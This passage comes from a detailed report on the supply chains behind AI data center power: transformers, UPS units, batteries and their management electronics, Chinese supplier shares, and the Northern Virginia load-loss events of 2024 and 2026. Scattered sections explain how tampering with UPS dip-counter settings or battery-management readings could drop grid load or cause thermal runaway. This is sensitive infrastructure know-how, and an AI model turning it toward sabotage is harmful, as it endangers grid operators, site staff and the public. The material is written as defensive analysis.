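There is little public evidence of specific deliveries. The most direct comes from Sieyuan Electric, a Chinese manufacturer that set up a US subsidiary in 2024. In a May 2026 press release, *Expanding in the High-Voltage Market, Advancing into North America*, the company says that its equipment already operates in data centers in several parts of North America. A photo caption in the release describes high-voltage breakers and disconnectors (switches that isolate equipment for maintenance) supplied to one of these sites. The release is marketing material and does not name the customer, but the claim is specific. The release also advertises breakers in as little as four months.

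Hainan Jinpan Smart Technology, a transformer maker, more than quadrupled its new data center orders in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. These orders are worldwide, and some of the equipment may not have shipped yet. China Money Network's *China’s Role in the Trillion-Dollar Data Center Boom* (2026) links the surge in demand for transformers to AI projects, particularly in North America. Jinpan told China Daily that its North American business consists mainly of distribution equipment on the customer's side of the grid connection, which it believes the August 2026 executive order does not cover. This suggests that Jinpan mostly sells transformers used inside a site and sells few of the very large units.

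The evidence that TBEA supplies data centers is weaker. Nikkei Asia describes the company as the world's largest transformer maker by capacity and reports that the value of its international contracts rose 66% in the first half of 2025, but names no data center among its customers. Wood Mackenzie reports that data centers have bought Chinese transformers above 100 MVA. This is credible because Wood Mackenzie tracks the market closely, but the firm does not say who made the transformers.

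### New factories outside China

Hitachi Energy (2026) broke ground in June on a $457 million factory in South Boston, Virginia, which it describes as the country's largest for large power transformers. The company expects the factory to be operating by 2028 and to reach full production later, according to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive. In Quebec, Hitachi Energy (2025) is spending $195 million to nearly triple its output of large transformers at Varennes. Hitachi Energy (2024) earlier announced projects including $60 million for a switchgear and breaker factory in Pennsylvania and $70 million for a distribution transformer factory in Mexico.

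Siemens Energy announced in February 2026 that it would invest $1 billion over two years in US production of transformers and gas turbines. RMI expects the new transformer capacity by 2027. GE Vernova spent $5.3 billion on a stake in the transformer maker Prolec in October 2025, but the deal covered existing factories and did not itself add capacity. The data center company Equinix has committed $350 million to help Hanley Energy make power distribution equipment in Ireland.

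*Making the connection* (2025), a summary of Wood Mackenzie research, counts nearly $1.8 billion of announced spending since 2023 on transformer production for North America. RMI considers the announced projects too small to close the gap between supply and demand by 2030. It says manufacturers have been cautious because past booms ended in busts, and US-made transformers cost 10 to 25% more than imported ones. US utilities also order more than 80,000 types of transformer, which makes mass production difficult.

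Factories in allied countries have little spare capacity. The order backlog at South Korea's HD Hyundai Electric grew 23% in the first half of 2026, to $8.5 billion. European grid operators plan to add 2,820 power transformers by 2035, and demand for grid equipment will rise sharply between 2028 and 2032, according to Chen's *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction*. American buyers will therefore face more competition for European output just as the new US factories start up.

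### Steel and copper

Most new factories will assemble transformers from scarce materials. Electrical steel is the hardest to replace because few mills can make the grain-oriented type that transformer cores need. The economist Dana Golden writes in *Yes, Transformers Are a Problem* that China produces 56% of the world's supply and the United States 12.5%. The only North American producer, Cleveland-Cliffs, can make 240,000 tons a year, while the region uses about 489,000. New transformer factories would widen that gap. Japan and South Korea also make this steel, so a Chinese export ban would not cut off US manufacturers completely, but they would have to compete with other buyers for a much smaller supply.

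RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*, a summary of a 2026 report, covers a wider range of equipment. RAND listed 220 components that AI data centers and their power supply need, then scored the critical ones on measures such as the number of suppliers and how much imports fluctuate. Large transformers and circuit breakers were among the most vulnerable transmission components, and switchboards and meters were among the most vulnerable on-site ones. Power generation equipment, such as gas turbines, was generally more vulnerable than transmission equipment, so developers who build their own power plants to avoid waiting for the grid face shortages too. A high vulnerability score doesn't mean that the supplier is Chinese, because the score measures the general fragility of a supply chain.

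To estimate how much equipment manufacturers can supply, Yao and Dvorkin project how many transformers, inverters, UPS units and similar devices the United States will need each year until 2030. They convert this demand into tons of metal and compare it with the amounts manufacturers are likely to obtain, based on past trade and industry data. Even with moderate growth, copper supply limits production in 2027, and steel and nickel come close to their limits by 2030. In 2027, supply meets only about half the need for data center transformers and a third of the need for UPS units. With faster growth, the shortage across all equipment reaches 28.5% by 2030, or 36.2% if the United States also loses 70% of its material supplies from countries outside its main alliances and trade partnerships.

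In Yao and Dvorkin's model, grid transformers remain fully supplied through 2029, but mostly because they get priority when metal is scarce. Yao and Dvorkin caution against concluding that these transformers are easier to supply.

Copper supply is unlikely to be the actual limit on transformer production. By the study's figures, the transformers that data centers will lack in 2027 would contain about 1,600 tons of copper, roughly a thousandth of what the United States uses in a year. Developers willing to fly transformers across the Atlantic could surely outbid other buyers for that much. Golden similarly argues that most metals become available once prices rise enough. Yao and Dvorkin use metals to represent manufacturing capacity because factory data are often confidential. Their results are better evidence that demand will exceed what the industry can make than that copper will cause the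 shortage.

### Are power electronics an equally serious bottleneck?

Golden argues that policymakers pay too much attention to transformers. Even with an unlimited supply of them, she writes, the United States would lack converters and other power electronics, the devices that use chips to convert or control electric power. The country has little capacity to make converters for long-distance DC lines, and domestic demand has been too low to attract new manufacturers. Some of the chips also depend on gallium, a metal that, unlike copper, could not be replaced quickly at any price if China stopped selling it.

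The argument is stronger for future data centers than for those now under construction. Most current sites don't depend on long-distance DC lines, and many power chips contain no gallium. The modeled UPS shortage supports Golden less than it might seem to, because it partly reflects the low priority of data center equipment in the model. Transformers and breakers, by contrast, have documented waits of two years or more.

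Solid-state transformers use fast power switches and a much smaller transformer to turn medium-voltage AC directly into 800-volt DC, and they contain almost no electrical steel. Golden reports that they can be up to 14 times smaller than the equipment they replace. The startup Amperesand planned to deliver its first commercial units in 2026. The bank UBS expects solid-state transformers to reach a 40% market share by 2030 and Chinese companies to gain ground, according to China Money Network.

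Wide adoption of solid-state transformers would ease the shortage of electrical steel but increase demand for power semiconductors, including types that need gallium. It would also make the chips harder to replace. Chips in a conventional transformer only monitor and control the equipment, but those in a solid-state transformer carry the power itself, so an owner who distrusted them would have to replace much of the device.

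## Uninterruptible power supplies

The control software in a UPS determines whether servers keep drawing power from the grid when the grid voltage dips. Many data centers in Northern Virginia used the same kind of protective logic in their UPSs, and when a power line fault occurred there in July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center load disconnected from the grid in less than 90 seconds. Western companies make most of the UPSs in large North American data centers, but they rarely disclose where the chips inside come from.

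### How a double-conversion UPS works

The rectifier first converts incoming AC into DC. A modern rectifier has transistors and, on each phase, an inductor, which is a coil that resists sudden changes in current. The transistors let current build up briefly in the inductors and then direct it into the DC side at a higher voltage. A 480-volt AC wave peaks at about 680 volts, and the rectifier can control the current properly only if the DC side stays above that peak.

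Capacitors on the DC side, or DC link, store a small reserve of energy. A 20-millifarad bank at 750 volts holds about 5,600 joules, which would run a one-megawatt load for less than six milliseconds. When the grid fails, the battery has to take over within that time. It feeds the same DC link, usually through its own converter. No mechanical switch has to move, so the servers' power is not interrupted.

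The inverter's transistors then chop the DC into pulses, and a filter smooths them into a clean 60-hertz wave. The pulses are wide near the wave's peak and narrow near zero.

A fourth part, the static bypass, connects the input directly to the output through heavy-duty electronic switches called thyristors. If the inverter fails or a short circuit overloads it, the bypass takes over within milliseconds. The inverter always keeps its wave in step with the grid so that the wave doesn't jump during this transfer. While the bypass is on, the servers have no protection from grid disturbances. Some operators still run their units this way routinely, in an "eco" mode that avoids the losses of converting the power twice. ERCOT's *Dynamic Modeling of AI Data Center Load in PSCAD Manual* (2026), from the grid operator for most of Texas, therefore simulates bypass, normal and battery operation as separate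 modes.

Not every data center uses large double-conversion units. *Incident Review*, a report by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes central units of 2 to 5 MW, units of 3 to 4 kW inside the racks, and diesel rotary units. A diesel rotary unit stores energy in a heavy flywheel, which keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine starts.

Without a UPS, a site cannot tolerate even brief power dips. Computing equipment can ride through at most one AC cycle, about 17 milliseconds, according to Watson (2025) in *Data Centers*, a presentation by the UPS maker Eaton. He warns that an AI site with no UPS could need several days to recover from a dip, because some machines would shut off and others would not. Eaton has an interest in this argument, which conflicts with the view of Meier and colleagues that some training sites can do without a UPS. Saved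 progress protects the training run, but operators still have to restart the machines.

### The controller and its chips

The controller is a digital signal processor (a chip built for fast repetitive arithmetic) or a similar microcontroller. It takes readings at the input, DC link, battery and output, and adjusts the next pulses thousands of times a second.

The same processor checks whether the grid supply is still usable. A rectifier that delivers constant power has to draw more current as the voltage falls, and its transistors can carry only a limited current. According to Watson, Eaton's units supply the full load from the grid until the voltage is 15% below normal. Between 15% and 30% below normal, the battery makes up whatever the rectifier can't supply. If the voltage falls further, the UPS disconnects from the grid and runs entirely on its battery.

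Each UPS module in the Argonne design carries 625 kilowatts at full load. This requires about 750 amperes in each conductor at the normal 480 volts, and about 885 amperes when the voltage drops to 85% of normal. If 885 amperes is the limit, the module can draw only about 515 kilowatts from the grid at 70% of normal voltage, and the battery has to supply the other 110 kilowatts.

Some units also respond to the grid's frequency. Eaton's can recalculate about every five milliseconds how much load to shift to the battery, based on how far the frequency has moved and how fast. This helps small on-site generators cope with sudden changes in load.

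| Part | What it does in a UPS | How hard it is to substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Signal processor or microcontroller | Runs the control program | Hard, because engineers have to adapt and retest the firmware |
| Gate driver | Turns the power transistors on and off, and shuts them down if the current spikes | Moderate, because the circuit board may need changes |
| Power module | Holds several power transistors in one package and carries the load current | Moderate where several makers use the same package, otherwise hard |
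| Current sensor | Measures current, often through the magnetic field around the conductor | Easier, though the unit needs recalibration |

The power module does the heaviest work, but the processor matters more for tampering because its firmware contains the thresholds and timers.

The network management card is a small computer with its own processor, firmware and network port. It sends alarms to the control room and can signal servers to shut down before the battery runs out. On many models, it also lets staff change settings, install firmware or switch the output off remotely. The fast control loop does not depend on the card, so technicians can normally remove it while the UPS keeps running. The card is still an obvious way in for an attacker, and researchers have found serious flaws in some models.

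### Who makes data center UPS units

The main suppliers to large North American data centers are Schneider Electric of France, Vertiv of Ohio, and Eaton, which is legally Irish but has most of its management in Ohio. Mitsubishi Electric and Toshiba of Japan also sell large units there. The three Western companies lead in much of the rest of the world, but in China they compete with strong domestic brands.

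Reliable market shares are hard to find, and any precise percentage for Chinese brands in North American data centers would be a guess. All three companies combine UPS sales with other products in their accounts, and estimates from market research firms depend on whether they count small office units, batteries and service contracts. Customs records group UPS units with chargers and other static converters.

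Huawei, the most prominent Chinese brand, sells large modular units to data centers in China and in many countries in Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America, and has some European customers. Its equipment is rare in US data centers, where federal restrictions on the company have discouraged buyers since 2019. Kehua and Kstar are smaller Chinese brands that sell mainly in China but also export, and neither has a visible presence in the largest US sites. Chinese companies also build power equipment that other firms sell under their own brands.

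The Western brands have long-standing operations in China. Vertiv was once part of the US company Emerson, which bought Huawei's power equipment business in 2001. Eaton acquired Santak, a UPS maker with a factory in Shenzhen, in 2008. Schneider also manufactures on a large scale in China. These factories supply both Chinese customers and export markets, so a Western-brand unit in a Virginia data center didn't necessarily come from one of them.

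Moving final assembly out of China is probably easier for UPS units than for transformers. According to Yao and Dvorkin, one megavolt-ampere of data center UPS capacity contains about 440 kilograms of steel, 86 of aluminum and 70 of copper, while a conventional transformer needs over a ton of steel for the same capacity. Much of a UPS consists of circuit boards and modules, which Chinese suppliers could ship to an assembly plant anywhere.

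The chips in a UPS are harder to trace than its brand. Data sheets for large units list efficiency, battery voltage and overload limits, but usually not the processor's model, its designer or the factory that made it. Yao and Dvorkin found that information on where grid equipment manufacturers get their subcomponents is often proprietary. Western, Japanese and Chinese companies all make suitable power modules. Without a parts list from the manufacturer, an owner cannot tell whether a Chinese export ban on a particular chip would affect a UPS.

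### The Northern Virginia load loss of July 10, 2024

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which diverts surges to the ground, failed on a 230 kV transmission line and caused a short circuit. Breakers at both ends disconnected the line in 42 milliseconds. They then closed again to test it, as breakers on such lines normally do, because many faults are brief. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit and voltage dip in the surrounding area. NERC recorded six dips in 82 seconds, with voltage between 25% and 40% of normal.

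| Dip | Seconds after the first | Cause | Duration in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The arrester failed | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends reclosed together | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | One end reclosed | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | The other end reclosed | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | The first end reclosed again | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | The other end reclosed again | 59 |

The voltage was low for only about a third of a second in total. The utility's equipment worked correctly and disconnected no customers, but data centers dropped about 1,500 MW of load by switching to their own backup power, and most of that load stayed off the grid for hours.

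A battery UPS that behaves as Eaton describes would have disconnected from the grid during any dip this deep, but it would normally have reconnected soon after the voltage recovered. Diesel rotary units usually stay on their engines until someone transfers them back by hand, which explains some of the lasting loss. Most of it came from a different mechanism, which the data center owners described to NERC.

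Many sites had a control scheme that counted dips, typically with a limit of three within one minute. After the first or second dip, the site could return to the grid. At the third, the scheme moved the load to the backup system and kept it there until staff reconnected it manually. This was presumably meant to protect the site from a supply that seemed to be failing. When the third dip came, about 16 seconds after the first, roughly 1,260 MW dropped off at once, 84% of the total.

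According to NERC's timings, no one-minute period contained more than four dips. With a limit of five dips instead of three, the scheme would not have triggered, and most of the lasting loss would probably not have happened.

Other records support the main figures. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), a presentation by a NERC engineer, lists about 60 separate data center loads at 25 to 30 substations, with losses of 2 to 85 MW each. NERC's review identifies the location only as the grid that covers the eastern part of the continent. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, places the event in the utility Dominion's area and also puts its size at about 1,500 MW.

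The loss raised the grid's frequency from 60 to 60.047 hertz, because power plants were suddenly producing more than customers used. The frequency took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators disconnected equipment that supports voltage to bring it back down. NERC found no serious harm to the grid.

About 60 loads at different sites responded to the same signal, most of them at the same moment, because their controls followed similar rules. No one had attacked them, and the data centers kept computing. NERC distinguishes the firmware that UPS vendors supply from the controls that data center owners set, and gives the dip counter as an example of the second. The cause was therefore a common design practice, more than the brand of UPS. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services, blames companies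 for copying reference designs from campus to campus without coordinating them with the utilities' reclosing schedules. An attacker who could change a similar setting at many sites could make them disconnect from the grid together without damaging any UPS.

### A larger repeat in 2026

Dominion's area had another loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and one of about 3,800 MW, the largest PJM has experienced, on July 22, 2026. In the 2026 event, a conductor pulled free from its fitting on a 230 kV line. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a PJM presentation that includes Dominion's preliminary findings, reports an immediate reclosing attempt, then others 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the initial fault. Those four times were within a second of the 2024 schedule.

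Dominion recorded the first loss, of 2,970 MW, 24 seconds after the initial fault. Four faults had occurred by then, so the timing fits a counter set to three dips, with some delay. But the preliminary findings do not attribute the loss to a counter, and PJM says only that the transfer probably resulted from how the sites handle voltage disturbances. The timestamps are also too inconsistent to show whether a counter was responsible. PJM's chart shows nearly the whole drop within about 36 seconds of the fault, while Dominion places a second loss of 1,099 MW almost a minute later.

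A different trigger, high voltage, caused that second loss. The first group's protective settings had taken so much load off the grid that its voltage rose, which set off the protective settings at more data centers. The sites returned to the grid within 30 minutes, much sooner than most had in 2024.

### New rules and new firmware

Until recently, data centers had little reason to stay connected to the grid during voltage dips. *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through* (2025) notes that grid rules typically required power plants to keep running through these dips, an ability called ride-through, but treated customers as passive. Grid operators knew little about how data centers would respond. After a first alert to the industry in September 2025, NERC found that grid models could not predict the behavior of about 25,500 of the 33,300 MW of data center load it evaluated, according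 to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

In May, NERC issued *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert at its highest level, asking grid planners to collect UPS settings and reconnection times from data centers and, where possible, to test new sites with voltage 10% above and below normal. Grid companies had to report their progress but face no penalty for failing to act. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of 2026 (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*).

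The standards passed NERC's final ballot in October. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that they would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. The loads that dropped in July 2024 averaged only about 25 MW, but a site can have several connections, so it is unclear how many of those sites would qualify. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November. NERC's first standards cover connection requirements and data for grid models. NERC expects to add minimum ride-through requirements in 2027.

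*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) describes a Texas rule that lets a data center cut its demand during a deep voltage dip but requires it to return to 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds after the voltage recovers. The rule exempts sites that were operating or had approval to connect by November 14, 2025. PJM proposed a similar two-second limit in September. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM filed its ride-through provisions in November.

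Utilities differ on how many dips a site must tolerate, which a two-second limit alone does not specify. Dominion requires large customers to ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, a pattern that closely resembles the 2024 event. American Electric Power, another utility in PJM's area, requires them to ride through only two consecutive disturbances. A counter that disconnects at the third dip would violate Dominion's rule but could satisfy American Electric Power's.

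UPS makers can meet many of the new requirements with software. In July 2025, Watson proposed that Eaton's units stay connected until the voltage falls to 50% of normal, instead of 70%, and restore demand in about one second after interruptions shorter than 150 milliseconds. He said this would be relatively easy to add to existing technology. The proposed settings would have covered the length of every dip in July 2024, but sites would still have had to remove or relax their counters.

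Johansen (2026), in *Making Data Centers Grid Friendly*, says that new firmware for two of Schneider's large UPS models meets the Texas rule and three others in North America, one of them only in part. He complains that the requirements keep changing and differ by region. A manufacturer can therefore change how its UPS units respond to the grid without replacing any chips, which makes repairs faster but also makes control over updates important for security.

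Some developers are adding equipment instead. Latitude Media's *As more data center trip off the grid* reports that Crusoe plans to deploy 5,000 MW of UPS units from ON.energy. These connect at medium voltage and can protect an existing campus without a major redesign. For older sites, Savalia expects that some fixes will need only new settings, some will need new firmware from the vendor, and others will need design changes that take years. He writes that some equipment now in service cannot ride through these faults at all.

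## Lithium batteries and their management electronics

AI data centers keep lithium batteries in server racks, in cabinets behind the UPS and in rows of containers outdoors. The cells in the racks come mostly from Japanese and Korean companies. The cells in the outdoor containers are mostly Chinese, even in systems sold under an American brand, and they hold far more energy. Every lithium battery needs a battery management system (BMS), the electronics that measure the cells and disconnect them when they exceed a limit. A fault or deliberate change in the BMS can leave servers without backup power or start a fire.

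### Three uses

A battery backup unit (BBU) sits in the rack and supports the same 48-volt DC supply as the server power supplies. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, places a battery shelf next to the power shelf (Hawkins, *Batteries for AI Data Centres*, 2026). Each shelf has six modules and needs only five, so one can fail without harm, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. A faulty BBU affects a single rack, while a faulty central uninterruptible power supply (UPS) can affect many. Operators with batteries in every rack can therefore leave out the central UPS. The president of Dynapack, a Taiwanese battery-module maker, expects BBUs to become standard in AI servers with an 800-volt DC supply, according to *AI server BBU demand triples battery-module capacity ahead of 800V HVDC rollout* (Lee, 2026).

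Battery cabinets behind a UPS serve a whole room or building. Hawkins says standby generators usually need 10 to 30 seconds to take over, though designers often provide several minutes of battery power in case a generator fails to start. Many of these batteries are lead-acid rather than lithium. The Coalition for a Prosperous America reports that lead-acid batteries meet about 90% of US demand for UPS batteries. That figure probably includes many small office units, and lithium's share in data centers is growing because it takes up less space and lasts longer.

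A battery energy storage system (BESS) serves the whole site from outdoor containers. One of its jobs is to smooth the load, because thousands of processors training a model together tend to compute at the same time and then pause together to exchange results. If a site's demand alternates every two seconds between 900 and 500 MW, a battery that supplies 200 MW in the high phase and absorbs 200 MW in the low phase keeps the site's draw from the grid at a steady 700 MW. Each phase moves only about 111 kilowatt-hours (kWh), so this job requires a lot of power but little energy.

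Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, simulated faster swings, at 16 and 25.6 cycles per second. Oscillations like these can twist the shafts of nearby power plant generators. *AI 데이터센터 전력 '밀리초 경쟁'⋯K배터리 3사, 저장 넘어 제어·안전* (황, 2026) reports that an 800 MW battery in the simulation reduced the swings in power and grid frequency and the strain on the shafts. The battery was grid-forming, meaning its inverter sets its own voltage and frequency instead of following the grid's. This ability comes from the inverter and its software, not from the cells. The 800 MW figure is not a recommended size.

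The other main job of batteries is to help a site start before it has a full grid connection. Cyprus Mail's *Battery storage firms eye AI demand but face grid, supply hurdles* (2026) quotes an analyst who says that a grid connection can take three to seven years in parts of the United States, far longer than it takes to build the data center. A battery generates no electricity, so it cannot power the site alone during the wait. But it can make on-site gas generators practical, because the generators react too slowly to follow an AI load by themselves. A utility may also connect the site sooner if the owner agrees to run on batteries when the grid is short of power.

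### How many cells each use needs

A 1 MW load running for five minutes uses 1,000 kilowatts × 5/60 hours, or about 83 kWh. A 3.2-volt, 100 ampere-hour (Ah) lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cell stores 320 watt-hours, so the load needs about 261 such cells, before losses and reserve.

In practice, power is a tighter limit than energy. Each of the 261 cells would have to deliver about 1,200 amperes, twelve times the current that empties it in an hour, and an ordinary storage cell would overheat. If the designer limits each cell to 400 amperes, the load needs 782 cells, which could power it for 15 minutes. Makers of UPS and rack batteries therefore compete on how much power a cell can deliver. Digital Today reports that Samsung SDI, a Korean battery maker, raised the output of its cylindrical rack cell from 120 to 200 watts. A 120-kilowatt rack would need 1,000 of the older cells or 600 of the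 new ones.

Running the same 1 MW for four hours takes 12,500 of the LFP cells, each delivering only 25 amperes. Ordinary cells can do this, so price matters most, which favors Chinese LFP. A site with five minutes of UPS backup and four hours of outdoor storage would have about 98% of its battery energy outdoors.

### How a battery management system works

A UPS or BESS connects cells in series to reach a useful voltage. A string of 240 LFP cells gives about 768 volts. The cells are never quite identical, and the first one to fill or empty limits the whole string, so the BMS has to monitor each cell.

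1. Measuring chips read the voltage of every cell and the temperature at several points. One chip commonly handles a dozen or more cells. At 16 cells per chip, the 240-cell string needs 15 chips.
2. A separate sensor measures the current through the string.
3. A microcontroller collects the readings, compares them with the limits and estimates the remaining charge.
4. If some cells are fuller than others, the measuring chips drain a little charge from them through resistors.
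5. As a reading nears its limit, the microcontroller tells the charger or inverter to reduce the current. If the reading still passes the limit, it opens the contactors, heavy electrically operated switches that disconnect the string.

An LFP cell's voltage limits are typically about 2.5 and 3.65 volts. The BMS also blocks charging below freezing, because charging at those temperatures can permanently damage the cells. A contactor normally needs a steady current to stay closed, so it opens if the BMS loses power. Rack units usually use transistors instead to disconnect the battery. A circuit diagram from ROHM, a Japanese chipmaker, shows pairs of power switches for charging and discharging, along with gate drivers, a current-sensing amplifier and battery management circuits.

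No sensor can measure a cell's charge directly. The BMS estimates it by adding up the current that has flowed in and out:

SOC(t) = SOC(0) − (1/Q) × ∫ I dt, integrated from 0 to t

SOC is the state of charge, where 1 is full and 0 is empty. Q is the capacity in ampere-hours, I is the current in amperes (positive when the battery discharges), and t is the time in hours. The formula ignores small losses during charging. If a 100 Ah cell delivers 300 amperes for two minutes, it discharges 10 Ah, and its state of charge falls by 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

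Small errors in the measured current add up. A sensor that reads half an ampere too high would shift the charge estimate by 12 Ah in a day, which is 12 percentage points for a 100 Ah cell. The BMS corrects this drift by comparing the estimate with the voltage of the resting cell. For LFP, the correction works well only near full or empty, because the resting voltage changes by only about a tenth of a volt between 20% and 90% charge. An error of one-hundredth of a volt can therefore move the estimate by several percentage points. Most systems reset the estimate when the battery is full.

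### What a wrong reading can do

If the estimated charge is too high, staff may expect five minutes of backup and get two. If an incorrect voltage or temperature reading falls outside its limits, the BMS may disconnect a healthy battery. During normal operation the site loses only its reserve, and an alarm should alert staff. During a power failure the disconnection can shut down the servers. If a BESS were disconnected, the grid or the site's gas generators would be exposed to the full swings of the load, so operators might have to slow the computing.

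A reading that is too low during charging can be more dangerous, because the BMS lets the cell overcharge. Ignoring a correct reading and keeping the contactors closed would have the same effect. An overcharged cell can go into thermal runaway, in which it heats up, releases flammable gas and can trigger the same reaction in neighboring cells. LFP resists this better than nickel-based chemistries but is not immune.

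Other safety devices catch some of these failures. A fuse stops the huge current of a short circuit without software, but it does not blow during overcharging, which happens at normal current. The charger measures only the total voltage of the string, so it can miss a single overcharged cell. In a 240-cell string at 840 volts, the average cell is at a safe 3.5 volts. If one cell were at 4.2 volts, the others would need to average only 0.003 volts below 3.5 for the total to remain 840. Some batteries therefore have a second protection chip that checks every cell and can disconnect the string without the microcontroller. An owner worried about tampering should ask whether the battery has this second chip and whether a firmware update can change the chip's limits.

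### Who supplies rack and UPS batteries

Rack units in North America appear to rely mainly on Japanese and Korean cells, at least by brand. Panasonic's *Empowering AI Stability at Scale* (2026) puts the company's share of distributed power supply systems for data centers at 80%, a figure Panasonic calculated from a Synergy Research survey. DIGITIMES's *Cloud giants drive BBU surge, battery module suppliers surf strong momentum* calls Samsung SDI the leading maker of BBU cells. The two claims may describe different markets, because Panasonic sells complete systems with its own cells, while Samsung SDI also supplies cells to module makers. Hyundai Motor Securities, a Korean brokerage, expects Panasonic, Samsung SDI and LG Energy Solution to meet most North American demand, according to Digital Today.

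Taiwanese companies build many of the battery modules. *BBU demand lifts Taiwanese battery module makers as AI server adoption expands* (Lee, 2026) names AES-KY, Simplo and STL as suppliers with growing sales. Panasonic makes its cells in Japan and its modules in Japan and Mexico. It plans to have three module plants in Mexico by fiscal 2028 and is spending ¥350 billion ($2.1 billion) on storage for AI data centers, according to *Panasonic выделила $2 млрд на расширение производства аккумуляторов для энергохранилищ ИИ ЦОД* (ServerNews, 2026).

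Chinese cell makers want a share of this market. The listing for MarketPublishers' *Global AI Server BBU Cells Market Research Report 2026* (2026) names seven of them, including EVE Energy, Ampace and Sunwoda, alongside Samsung SDI, LG and Panasonic. Being listed does not mean that a company sells many cells. One of the seven, BAK Power, has developed a high-power cell with a British materials company and expects to have evaluation samples from late 2026, according to Data Centre & Network News' *BAK Power develops battery cell for AI data centre backup*. Customers usually test backup cells at length before they buy, so this one is unlikely to be in many racks before 2028.

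Korean-brand cells may also come from Chinese factories. Samsung SDI and LG both have plants in China that make cylindrical cells, the shape that most rack units use, and neither company publishes which plants supply which data centers. Panasonic's production in Japan makes the origin of its cells clearer.

The picture is more mixed for UPS cabinets. MarketsandMarkets' *Data Center Battery Companies* lists China's CATL, the world's largest battery maker, with LG, Samsung SDI, Tesla and Panasonic as the main suppliers of UPS and storage batteries for data centers, but does not separate the two uses. Samsung SDI has a strong position in lithium UPS batteries. The Korea Times' *Samsung SDI, LG Energy Solution vie for AI data center market* (2026) reports the company's claim that its latest UPS battery was the first to meet every requirement of a large indoor fire test. Fire safety matters more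 for UPS cabinets than for outdoor batteries because the cabinets stand inside the building. Lead-acid batteries also carry a China-related risk because they need antimony, and China has restricted exports of that metal to the United States.

### Who supplies site storage

Chinese companies dominate the market for site storage cells. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *US EV demand shift and BESS growth* reports that CATL, its Chinese rivals BYD and CALB, and LG together met more than 60% of world demand for vehicle and storage batteries in 2025. Hithium, another Chinese company, reached the top ten without making vehicle cells, while Samsung SDI and Panasonic fell to eighth and ninth.

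American companies are prominent sellers of the finished systems. Tesla makes the Megapack, a battery container with its own inverter. Fluence, a storage company, was working on more than 30 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of data center projects worldwide by May 2026, according to Cyprus Mail. Some of these projects may never become orders.

### AI sites and the origin of their cells

The best-documented case is Colossus 2, the Memphis data center that Elon Musk's xAI began and SpaceX now owns. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks data centers by satellite, estimates the site's current computing load at 946 MW and says its battery facility was connected in September 2025. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counts 720 Megapacks in a satellite image from July 2026. SpaceX puts the site's battery capacity at 3.3 GWh, according to the Russian article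 *Colossus 2 набирает мощность* (2026).

The container count is compatible with the full capacity of 3.3 GWh. Tesla had not yet begun to make its larger Megapack 3, so the containers in the image were probably an older model that holds about 3.9 megawatt-hours (MWh). At that size, they would have held 2.8 GWh in July, with more containers to come. The full 3.3 GWh could run a 946 MW load for about three and a half hours. Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) roughly agrees, saying the batteries could let the campus leave the grid for four hours when the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional power company, asks large users to cut demand.

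Colossus 2 also shows how a battery can help a site start early. The data center began operating in January 2026 with gas turbines. TVA connected it to the grid only around the start of December, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026). Musk says the connection will add almost a gigawatt, but TVA did not confirm that figure.

Neither company has said who made the cells, but most are probably Chinese. Tesla's finance chief warned in April 2025 that tariffs would hit the storage business hard, and Electrek explains that the business relied almost entirely on Chinese LFP cells. A year later he said "most of the battery cells are procured from China", according to Energy-Storage.news' *Tesla reports declines in quarterly energy storage revenues and deployments* (2026). American Machinist's *Tesla and LG Aligned for LFP Cells* names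 CATL and BYD among the suppliers.

The timing of sales makes this more likely. Cyprus Mail reports that Tesla earned $430 million from storage sales to xAI in 2025. Tesla had almost no other source of LFP cells at the time. Its energy business took in nearly $12.8 billion that year, according to Supply Chain Dive, and Electrek gives its storage deliveries as 46.7 GWh. Dividing revenue by deliveries gives about $270 per kWh, which implies that xAI bought roughly 1.6 GWh, perhaps half of what Colossus 2 will have. The estimate is rough because the revenue includes home batteries and solar equipment, and some of the Megapacks may have gone to Colossus 1. Cleanview, which maps energy projects, finds 119 Megapacks at that older site, with a capacity of about 120 MW.

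Less is known about other sites. Calibrant Energy agreed to supply a 31 MW, two-hour battery for a campus of the developer Aligned in the Pacific Northwest, but the cell maker is not public. Near Cheyenne, Wyoming, the pipeline company Enbridge is building an energy project for Meta with Tesla batteries, according to Teslarati. The cells could be Chinese or American, depending on when Tesla delivers the batteries. These cases are too few to establish a market share, but no large AI site is publicly documented to use storage without any Chinese cells.

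### The Chinese share at each layer

| Layer | Chinese position |
|---|---|
| LFP cathode material | 99% of world output |
| LFP cells | 99% of world output in 2024 |
| BMS boards | No reliable share; Chinese cell makers often supply them with the cells |
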